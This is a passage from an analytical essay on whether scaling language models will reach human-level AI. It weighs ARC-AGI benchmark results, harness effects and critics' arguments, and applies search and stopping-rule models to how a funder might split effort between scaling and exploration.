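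Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also rose quickly. The best entry in its 2025 competition, which limited entrants' computation, scored 24%, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives 90.4% for Anthropic's model in July 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the main new method of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against feedback and improves it. Some networks with only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored competitively without pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of data. Networks that small are not close to human-level AI, so a good score on these puzzles is, by itself, only weak evidence that a system is close.

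The foundation also suspects that companies have trained their models too heavily on puzzles like the benchmark's. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC-AGI. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It thinks developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, which leaves much less for a model to work out during the test.

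### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to learn by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning. People with no preparation solved all the games. The best AI model at launch scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

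The results depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model the game's state, passes back its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. These scores are from its official tests on unpublished games.

| Model | Official score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch, March 2026) | 0.37% |
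| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The middle scores in the table come from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the last is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Even these aren't perfectly comparable. With Opus 4.8, ARC Prize introduced a prompt that invited models to carry notes from one move to the next, and it didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also tested Opus 5 only at "high" reasoning effort, while Astra's 62.7% is from its maximum setting. At "high", Astra scored 54.8%.

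Part of the early failure came from the harness. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score, but the explanation is plausible and ARC Prize's own later tests support it.

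ARC Prize tested Astra on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. Astra scored 99.9%. Many reports mistakenly compared this with the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledges that it made this mistake too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase over Sol within a few months.

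Astra's results also show that a flattening curve can be misleading about how close a model is to its limit. On the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from "high" to the next setting and then to the maximum moved the score from 54.8% to 59.3% and then 62.7%. On the Provider Adapter, the same model scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". The Standard scores were limited largely by what the model could carry from one move to the next, and longer thinking did little to make up for that. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases, so it matters which input is being increased when a plateau appears.

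A change to the harness is good evidence about the approach only if it works on unfamiliar problems. According to The Decoder, in an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness, but 0% on a game that was new to it. The harness builders had presumably supplied much of the understanding needed for the first game. The Provider Adapter does nothing specific to any game, so Astra's result is much harder to dismiss.

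The scoring formula can also make steady improvement look like a sudden breakthrough. For each level, it divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the AI took, and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI takes 160, the AI scores 0.4%. Repeatedly halving the AI's actions would raise its score to 1.6%, 6%, 25% and then 100%. This pattern is surprisingly similar to the table, but the formula probably isn't the main explanation. ARC Prize observed that the best models either fail to understand a game or, once they do, play it about as efficiently as people. The improvement came mostly from understanding more games.

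By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and between 97% and 99.1% for the leading models from Google and Anthropic. These may come from the more generous harness, so they may not be comparable with the scores in the table above. Even so, progress was fast, as every model had scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March. That month, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, interpreted poor results on a preview of the benchmark as showing that the systems "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". Those results were equally consistent with a weakness that a few months of ordinary development could fix.

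### Scaling, a new approach, or both

Whether o3 was a success for scaling depends on what someone meant by scaling before o3 appeared. If they meant training larger versions of the same model on more data, which is how Chollet uses the term, then scaling failed on ARC-AGI-1 and a different method succeeded. If they meant the whole line of development that the large AI companies were following, then o3 counts, because OpenAI built it on a language model and gained a new way to turn computation into better answers. *ARC-AGI-3* calls reasoning at test time "a second scaling paradigm".

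Exploration and scaling together best explain o3's results. Exploration produced the method, which then made further scaling worthwhile. The funder in the example would have been wrong either to keep buying larger versions of the old model or to abandon language models.

The causes of the jumps on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to separate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" (reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding successful behaviour). That covers nearly everything a company might do. Scale probably still mattered. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored only 2.8% in October 2026, well after Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. If a new method had been enough on its own, the smaller model would probably have benefited more.

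Some of the gain may also have come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private benchmark of interactive puzzles, and found that it improved on Opus 4.8 overall, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. On one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that this could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total score. Opus 5 probably became better at unfamiliar puzzles in general, and improved even more on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3.

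So "scaling suffices" needs to be stated more carefully before anyone assigns it a 50% probability. It can mean narrowly that enlarging today's systems without changing them will be enough, or broadly that enlarging them will be enough when combined with the improvements the same companies would make along the way. ARC-AGI-1 is strong evidence against the narrow version but hardly any evidence against the broad one. In arguments about scaling, one side often attacks the narrow version while the other defends the broad one.

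### The case that scaling is not enough

Before leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains the alternative that he and others have left large companies to pursue. A large language model (LLM) learns by predicting the next piece of text. LeCun's proposed system would instead compress what it sees and hears into an abstract description, without unnecessary detail, and learn to predict what its actions would change. This "world model" would let it simulate actions before taking them.

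The main argument for changing the approach is that people learn from far less experience than current AI does. The article's author learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, whereas Waymo's driving system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Waymo's system isn't a language model, so the comparison suggests a more general weakness in how current AI learns.

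One reply is that a learner driver already has many years of experience seeing and moving about, which the 50 hours don't include. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a more direct reply. On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, in games it had to figure out by playing. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and acknowledged that it hadn't. But the games are short, with fixed rules and definite goals. A system that learns one in a few dozen moves may still be unable to learn a job over several months.

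Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks break down in situations unlike those they were trained on. He considers scaling an observed trend that can end, like Moore's Law. In a talk reported by R&D World, he said people had been promising him for 25 years that a little more data would solve the problem. Marcus wants hybrid systems with specialised parts because he thinks different parts of the mind work in different ways. His warning about trends is correct, but forecasters can't use it to predict when this one will end. It would have applied equally well in March 2026, just before scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 62.7%.

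The ARC Prize Foundation argues more specifically in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models can automate a field only when the underlying model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. Programming meets both conditions, but much other work doesn't. On this view, companies can keep adding fields one at a time, at considerable expense, without ever producing a system that adapts to a new field as a person does. The best reply is that they might add so many fields that the remaining difference hardly matters, or that skill at checking and correcting answers might carry over to fields without exact checks. Neither has happened yet to the extent that human-level AI would require, and it's unclear how to tell in advance whether either will.

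The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of the field along with a survey of 475 people. TechSpot reports that 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to The Decoder, the panel behind the report named weaknesses in areas including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past episodes and causal reasoning.

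This is useful evidence that scepticism about scaling isn't confined to a few well-known critics. However, 67% of the respondents worked in academia, where few people can train the largest models or see unreleased ones. Academics may also be freer than company employees to say that the companies' plan won't work. The wording of the question is a more important limitation, because someone who expects companies to reach human-level AI by combining larger models with several new training methods could still answer that scaling current approaches is unlikely to be enough. The 76% is therefore evidence mainly against the narrow version. The survey was also done before models did well on ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3, and some of the respondents may have changed their minds.

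### The case for continuing on the present line

The simplest argument for continuing to scale language models is that scaling keeps working. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop, and suggests that language models may reach AGI before any of the alternatives is ready. Extrapolation has also worked well recently. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, Alberto remarked that AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued. AI did so that September, on the Provider Adapter.

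Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a reason to expect the pieces to reinforce each other. He told an interviewer in 2026 that better pretraining makes every later step easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes when it tries out ideas and learns from the results. He described progress as a rising floor, with models still uneven but eventually able to do almost any intellectual task at a computer. R&D World quotes him as saying OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, some months before he said AGI had arrived. This figure can't measure the remaining effort, for the same reason that solving nine of ten sub-problems can't. His claims may also be biased, because OpenAI's value depends on people believing him.

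Critics can answer that they expected success on benchmarks. In early 2025, Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described a slow and a fast path to AGI and observations that would distinguish them. Benchmark results keep improving on both paths, but on the slow one the gains stay within neatly packaged tasks with clear right answers. On the fast path, the training methods extend to messier work, people give AI agents increasingly long tasks, and the agents follow a sensible plan for hours at a time and resist attempts to trick them.

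The ARC-AGI results are weaker evidence than they first appear when measured against that list. ARC-AGI-3 requires exploration and planning without a stated goal, which agents on Newman's slow path handle badly, so Astra's result somewhat favours the fast path. But each game is still a self-contained task that a computer can score exactly. A forecaster would learn more from seeing whether an AI can run a marketing campaign using a company's scattered files, which is close to one of Newman's examples.

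Newman's fast path also requires more than scaling. He expected it to need about one breakthrough a year comparable to reasoning models, including a way for AI to keep learning after training. So someone can expect fast progress and still agree with Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". The disagreement is about whether the missing discoveries will improve language models or replace them.

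### Large training efforts that disappointed

Marcus treats several expensive projects as experiments whose results count against scaling. His examples from 2025 are Meta's Llama 4, which he says "fell off the curve", and GPT-5, which he had predicted would be underwhelming and found "just okay". *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* (2026) adds a new Meta model, which was good but not what Mark Zuckerberg had hoped for, and the models of Elon Musk's company xAI. Most of xAI's founders had left, and Musk had conceded that the company was "not built right first time around" and said he was rebuilding it from its foundations.

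Musk's admission fits bad execution at least as well as a failed approach. A company can have plenty of computers and still choose its data poorly or lose its best researchers. Outsiders can't be sure which explanation is right without an independent account of how Meta and xAI carried out these projects. But if language models in general had reached a limit, every company building them should have run into it at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic kept improving with broadly the same approach, so the trouble was more likely specific to Meta and xAI.

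A funder also has to count the successes, because counting only failures or only successes will make them very confident for no good reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large training run fails 60% of the time if a different approach is needed, and 30% of the time if scaling suffices, since some runs go wrong anyway. Starting from 33%, two independent failures would lower the chance that scaling suffices to 11%. If two other runs succeeded in the same period, the chance would rise to 28%.

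Bad execution can also become an excuse. If people blame management for every disappointing run and treat every good one as proof of the approach, no result could count against scaling. Bad execution is most credible as an explanation when there are signs of trouble apart from the disappointing model, such as the departures at xAI, or when the same company later succeeds with a similar budget and better methods.

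### Mistakes in keeping score

It is easy to move the target after seeing a result. People do this if they took the early failures on ARC-AGI-3 as proof that AI can't learn on its own, and now say that the games never tested real learning. The ARC Prize Foundation replaces its benchmarks whenever AI catches up and describes the gap it wants to measure as "definitionally a moving target", but it has a better defence than most. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI. Chollet also wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is consistent, but its drawback is that no single result can satisfy it.

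Optimists, by contrast, lower the target. When Huang said earlier in 2026 that AGI had been achieved, his working definition was an agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Plenty of human employees couldn't build Nvidia either, but doing "virtually any cognitive task" is clearly a much higher standard than making one successful app.

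Another mistake is to treat the benchmark as the target. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ARC-AGI tasks are a very specific kind of problem, in which the solver has to find the simplest rule that produces a single correct solution. Much of people's daily work isn't like that. Benchmarks also become less informative as developers train for them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading ones often saturate within two years of release, and recommend private test sets that evaluators keep refreshing. A system that fails a benchmark lacks something it needs, at least in that set-up, but a pass shows only that this particular gap has been closed.

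The last mistake is to call every success "scaling" in hindsight. This is easy to do because reasoning models, refinement loops and better memory all became part of the usual approach soon after they worked. Before the next tenfold increase, the funder and the team should write down which changes would still count as the same approach and what score each hypothesis predicts on a stated harness. If the team then succeeds only after a change not on the list, the success is partly due to exploration.

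## Dividing effort between scaling and exploration

After three failed tenfold increases, the funder in the invented example thinks there is a one in three chance that scaling is enough, and an 11% chance that the next tenfold increase will succeed. That increase would take another 9,000 units of effort, which could instead go into searching for a different approach. To keep the choice simple, suppose that no other organisation is working on the problem.

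### Which project to try first

Economists have a standard way to decide in what order to try uncertain projects. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher called Pandora who faces several closed boxes. Each contains a prize of unknown size, and she must pay to open it. She can stop at any time, but she keeps only the best prize she has found. A firm developing rival technologies for the same product is in a similar position, because it will use only one of them.

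Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, which is the guaranteed prize that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. She should open boxes in order from the highest reservation price to the lowest, and stop once the best prize she has found is worth more than the reservation price of every closed box.

The best project to start with can be the one that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop either of two production processes, or one after the other. Alpha costs 15 and will save 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes longer, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 after costs and omega only 19.7. But the department does slightly better by starting with omega, for an expected 56.3 against 55.9. If omega succeeds, the department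 doesn't have to pay for alpha, and if omega fails, it can still develop alpha. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, explains that in a similar case, opening the safer box first wouldn't help the searcher decide whether to open the other one, because she would open it whatever she found.

Someone trying to build human-level AI is after the same prize whichever project produces it, which makes the rule much simpler. Suppose two projects cost c₁ and c₂ and have chances p₁ and p₂ of success, and the funder will try the other one if the first fails. The chance that at least one succeeds doesn't depend on the order, so only the expected cost matters. Starting with project 1 costs, on average,

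c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂

and starting with project 2 costs

c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁

Project 1 should therefore go first if p₁c₂ is greater than p₂c₁, which is the same as saying that

c₁/p₁ < c₂/p₂

The funder should start with the project that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of success. Weitzman gets the same result from his general formula, in which a project that costs c and yields R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a reservation price of R − c/p. The formula also implies that the funder should fund nothing if c/p is greater than R for every project.

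### Scaling up or funding twenty small projects

Suppose the 9,000 units could fund twenty exploratory projects at 450 units each. If a different approach is needed, each project independently has a 1% chance of finding one. (All these figures are invented.) The chance that all twenty fail is then 0.99^20, or 82%, so the chance of at least one success is 18%. The funder thinks there's a two in three chance that a different approach is needed, so the overall chance that one is needed and found is 12%.

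| Use of 9,000 units | Chance of success | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold scale-up | 11% | 81,000 |
| Twenty projects, 1% each | 12% | 74,000 |
| Twenty projects, 0.5% each | 6% | 142,000 |

Exploring first and scaling up first are equally good when the chance per project is about 0.9%. The funder should explore first if the chance is 1%, but scaling up first is much better if it is 0.5%.

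Nobody can measure an exploratory project's chance of success well enough to tell 1% from 0.5%. Even if the funder had records of 1,000 similar projects, they would expect only about ten successes if the chance were 1% and five if it were 0.5%, and luck could easily hide the difference. In practice there are no such records, because exploratory projects are unlike each other and people rarely write down the ones that failed. A researcher who claims that an idea has a 1% chance rather than 0.5% is therefore mostly expressing enthusiasm for it.

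The table also overstates the case for exploration, because it compares different kinds of success. The 11% is the chance of reaching human-level AI, while the 12% is only the chance of finding an approach that could reach it. Researchers would still have to develop that approach, and the difficulty of doing so is also unknown. If one in ten of the approaches found failed at full scale, the exploratory figure would drop to 10.9%, slightly below the figure for scaling, even before counting the effort of development.

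Weitzman assumed that the boxes are independent, but these two options aren't, because either scaling suffices or it doesn't, and a failure on one side makes the other look better. The chance that scaling suffices would rise from 33% to 38% if all twenty exploratory projects failed, and fall to 25% if the scale-up failed instead. This dependence doesn't change which of the two should go first, since the derivation used only the chance that the first one fails. However, Weitzman warned that the best strategy can become very complicated when projects carry information about each other. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that a rule based on reservation prices still works for a large class of ways a searcher might learn along the way.

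### Splitting the money

Weitzman's rule gives an order in which to try options, but organisations usually try several at once. Weitzman acknowledged that his model leaves out parallel search, which he thought would be hard to model well.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers how people should divide their effort among the separate problems in a field. If they know each problem's difficulty and benefit, they should start with the one that has the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. If they know neither, they should work on all the problems in parallel with equal resources. He conjectures that if they know only the benefits, they should still work in parallel, but give each problem resources in proportion to its benefit.

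The log-uniform prior gives a similar result when several approaches could reach the same goal. The chance of success from one more unit of effort is inversely proportional to the effort an approach has already received, so the first units spent on a neglected approach are worth much more than the next units spent on a well-funded one. The best division equalises these returns, so total effort on each approach should be proportional to its chance of success per order of magnitude of effort. If an untried approach were half as promising as scaling on this measure, and scaling had already received 1,000 units, the untried approach should receive about 500 before scaling gets any more (these figures are also invented).

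This is a better argument for funding some exploration than the comparison of 11% with 12%, because it doesn't require the alternative to be more promising than scaling. But it assumes that somebody has already thought of the alternative and that small amounts of effort can succeed. If the untried approach needs at least 5,000 units to work, the first 500 achieve nothing by themselves, and a funder who spreads the money over too many approaches may leave all of them below the minimum.

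### When to give up on an approach

The stopping rule is simplest with a constant hazard rate. Suppose a team works on one approach and begins with a probability p₀ that it can succeed. If it can, the team has a constant chance of success λ per year, however long it has been trying. If it can't, the team will never succeed. After t years of failure, the probability that the approach works is

p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

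where e^(−λt) is the chance that an approach that does work would still have failed by now.

Let c be the yearly cost of continuing and V the value of success. Over the next short period dt, the team pays c dt for a chance p(t)λ dt of gaining V, so continuing is worth it only while p(t)λV is greater than c. The stopping threshold, the probability below which further effort isn't worth its cost, is therefore

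p* = c/(λV)

When deciding whether to continue, it is enough to consider the immediate future. Further failure only makes the prospects worse, so if the next month of work isn't worth funding, no later month will be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.2 a year, V = 100 and c = 4 a year. The threshold is 4/(0.2 × 100), or 20%. If the team hasn't succeeded, its belief that the approach can work falls to this threshold after 6.9 years. An approach that can work has a 75% chance of succeeding by then and a 25% chance of being abandoned. Before starting, the team should therefore expect a 37.5% chance of success, a 50% chance of correctly giving up on an approach that can't work, and a 12.5% chance of giving up on one that can. The last possibility doesn't mean the rule is wrong, because the team could avoid it completely only by never giving up.

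| Change to the example | Threshold | Years before stopping | Chance of abandoning a workable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6.9 | 25% |
| Success half as frequent (λ = 0.1) | 40% | 4.1 | 67% |
| Success twice as frequent (λ = 0.4) | 10% | 5.5 | 11% |
| Prize twice as large (V = 200) | 10% | 11.0 | 11% |

The team should persist longest when the hazard rate is intermediate. It should give up early if the rate is low, because another year of work is unlikely to succeed, and fairly early if the rate is high, because each failed year is strong evidence that the approach won't work.

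*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003) derives a threshold of this kind for someone choosing between a safe source of income and a risky one that may never pay. The cost of continuing with the risky one is the safe income given up. For the team, c should likewise include whatever its staff and computers could achieve elsewhere. If exploration would be worth a net 2 a year, c in the example rises from 4 to 6, the threshold rises to 30%, and the team should stop after 4.2 years. V should also include everything that success would bring in later years, so a team that looks only at its immediate returns will give up too soon.

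The model in Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) adds a delay between making an investment and learning its result. Large training projects can have a similar delay, since a company may have to order computers for the next AI model before it knows how well the last one works. The funder's belief is therefore always somewhat out of date, and some of the money they commit will turn out to have been unnecessary.

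### When failure is a reason to continue

The case for stopping looks quite different under the log-uniform prior, because each tenfold increase that fails makes the next one more likely to succeed, up to the upper end of the prior's range.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each tenfold increase costs 10 (again, invented figures), perhaps because computation keeps getting cheaper. A step then needs at least a 10% chance of success to justify its cost. The first step, at 8.3%, doesn't seem worthwhile, but the fourth, at 11.1%, does. A funder who looked only one step ahead would never begin, even though they would have continued if somebody else had paid for the first three failures.

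Considering the whole plan solves this puzzle. The six steps together have a 50% chance of winning the prize, which gives an expected payoff of 50. The expected cost is 47.5, since the funder stops as soon as a step succeeds. The plan is therefore just worth starting, and it becomes more attractive as it goes on. The simple threshold works under a constant hazard rate because prospects only get worse, but it can give the wrong answer when prospects improve.

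However, if computation doesn't get cheaper, each tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the one before. In the running example, the next increase takes 9,000 units for an 11.1% chance of success, and the one after that would take 90,000 for 12.5%, so the cost per chance of success rises almost ninefold. Failure therefore makes persistence more attractive only if the price of effort falls about as fast as the required amount grows. The argument also needs a defensible upper limit, and someone who has become attached to a project will probably choose one that justifies continuing.

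It can also make sense to return to an abandoned approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies a searcher who can't tell whether failure means that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. The searcher would never return to an abandoned approach if the difficulty were known, but when it's unknown, the best policy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. When a new approach also fails, the problem itself looks harder, so the old approach's failure is weaker evidence against it. A funder who moves money from scaling to exploration should therefore keep enough people and records to move it back.

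### Income along the way

A language model that falls well short of human-level AI can still earn money, whereas a failed exploratory project usually earns nothing. The calculations so far leave out this advantage of scaling. Weitzman acknowledged that his rule can fail when projects bring in rewards during the search. It may then be best to start with a cheap, safe project that earns a modest amount along the way, even if it's unlikely to be the final choice.

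These rewards are no longer modest for the AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in 16.3 billion dollars in the first half of 2026 and spent 8.95 billion on computation for all purposes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to a billion dollars, in the second quarter, but had an operating loss of 693 million over the half-year.

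In the stopping example, suppose that sales cover 3 of the 4 units the team spends each year. The net cost of continuing is then 1 unit a year, so the threshold falls from 20% to 5% and the team should continue for 14.7 years instead of 6.9. If sales covered the whole cost, the team should never stop. A company can therefore have good reasons to keep scaling long after it stops believing that scaling will lead to human-level AI, so outsiders can't infer what it believes from its decision to continue.

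Long contracts have a similar effect. Tom's Hardware adds up Anthropic's deals for computing capacity to roughly 800 billion dollars between 2026 and 2036, combining minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates. Anthropic can't leave most of the deals unless the supplier fails to deliver, and some require a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Money that a company has to pay anyway isn't a cost of continuing. But these contracts commit Anthropic only to buying computation, so it could use the same chips to test a quite different approach, as long as that approach runs well on them. The contracts would be a much bigger obstacle to an approach that needed little computation and many more researchers.

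### Cheap tests and ideas that need scale

The main advantage of exploration is that a researcher can often test an idea on a small model and drop it if it fails. In Weitzman's search model, Pandora must pay the full cost of opening a box before she learns what is inside. Weitzman notes that his model also omits the option of stopping partway.

This option can be very valuable. Suppose each exploratory project has a 0.5% chance of success, as in the pessimistic version, and a small test costs 45 units, compared with 450 for a full project, and screens out nine in ten of the ideas that don't work (invented figures). The funder then spends about 90 units per idea, so 9,000 units cover 100 ideas instead of twenty. If the test never rejects a good idea, the overall chance of finding a new approach rises from 6% to 26%, more than twice the scale-up's chance of success.

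But some ideas work only at scale and will fail a small test. If three quarters of the good ideas failed, the 26% chance would drop to 8%. If nine in ten failed, it would drop to 3%, and the funder would have done better to pay for twenty full projects without testing. The value of small, cheap tests therefore depends on how well their results predict results at full scale, which is hard to know for a kind of method that nobody has run at full scale.

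The same problem can lead researchers to underrate an approach for decades. Neural networks were an old idea by the time researchers had enough computation and data to show what the networks could do. A funder who had tested them on 1970s computers would probably have given up on them. This is another reason to revisit abandoned approaches, especially when computers have become much faster since the last attempt.

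### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for relying on computation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helped in the short run, but that general methods able to use more computation eventually did better. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs built around human understanding of the game. He described similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and named search and learning as the methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

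In the essay, Sutton advises researchers to prefer methods that improve as computation grows. People often cite this as a reason to keep scaling language models, but the funder could also follow it by exploring new methods that improve with computation. In terms of Weitzman's rule, the lesson should raise the funder's estimate for exploratory projects based on search or learning, and lower it for projects that depend on hand-written knowledge. It counts against some of the hybrid systems that Marcus wants, but not against exploration in general.

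Sutton himself doubts that language models are the best example of the bitter lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he accepted that they use enormous amounts of computation, but pointed out that they also take in a great deal of human knowledge from their training text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Language models would then be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost to a more scalable one.

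The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. For example, people designed the structure that lets an image-recognition network identify an object wherever it appears in a picture, so the network didn't have to learn this from data. He also objected that the growth in cheap computation was slowing. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, argued the same year that built-in knowledge matters more where data is scarce.

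Brooks's first point is a good reply to anyone who thinks computation alone is enough, but Sutton could accept it, since a designed structure can be general and still benefit from more computation. The point about cost matters more to the funder. Sutton's history covers decades in which the same money bought far more computation every few years, so waiting for more computation often cost less than designing better methods. A company that gets its next tenfold increase in computation mostly by spending ten times as much can't count on the same savings from waiting.

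Sutton's examples, chosen in hindsight, also leave out the general methods that never worked. A funder in 1980 who agreed with him completely would still have had to guess which general method to back, and might have waited thirty years for the result.

### What laboratories spend their computation on

The leading companies don't publish how they divide their effort between scaling and exploration. The closest evidence concerns final training runs, which produce the models that companies release. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of these runs with total spending on computation for research and development.

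| Company | Period of spending | Computation for R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5 billion dollars | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 141 million dollars | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 216 million dollars | 12.3% |

The rest went to things like experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate), and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu suggest that companies trailing the leaders should need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

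These estimates are rough. The OpenAI total comes from press reports of documents that the company showed investors, partly based on projections. The reports gave 3 billion dollars for training and 1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost is for a single video model, which likely cost between 5 million and 51 million dollars. The shares also measure only spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

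The computation used in a model's final training run is a poor measure of the effort behind it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its training run was smaller. A forecaster who counted only final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was putting in less effort, but its spending on computation for research and development was projected to rise from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to 9 billion in 2025.

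Denain and Wu use "exploration" for everything that comes before the final training run, and by that definition OpenAI spent 90% of its research computation on it. Their definition is much broader than a search for a different approach, and most of the activities they list can serve the existing approach. For example, a company might train fifty small language models to choose the best mixture of data for a large one, which would be preparation for scaling. OpenAI's reported 3 billion dollars for "training" was about six times the estimated cost of its final runs, so even spending that the company labelled as training seems to have included a lot of preparatory work.

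Some experiments explore new approaches. Reasoning models came out of a company that was also scaling language models, and the company might have recorded the early work on them in its accounts in the same way as a routine test. Exploration may also use little computation early on, when it is mostly a few people thinking and running small programs. A company could then have a third of its researchers working on new approaches while they used 2% of its chips.

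More recent accounts don't settle the matter. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computation in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, but the filing doesn't give separate figures for the three. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's 2026 computing commitments at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so the shares from 2024 may no longer hold.

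To measure exploration, a company would have to sort its experiments by whether the results would still matter if scaling turned out not to be enough. Tests of data mixtures for the next language model would mostly not count as exploration, while a small trial of a new way of learning would. The funder in the example can ask the team to label each project this way before it starts. Outsiders can only put an upper limit on how much the large companies are exploring. For OpenAI in 2024, that limit was about 90% of its research computation, and the true figure could be far lower.

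## How rival labs and funders change the division

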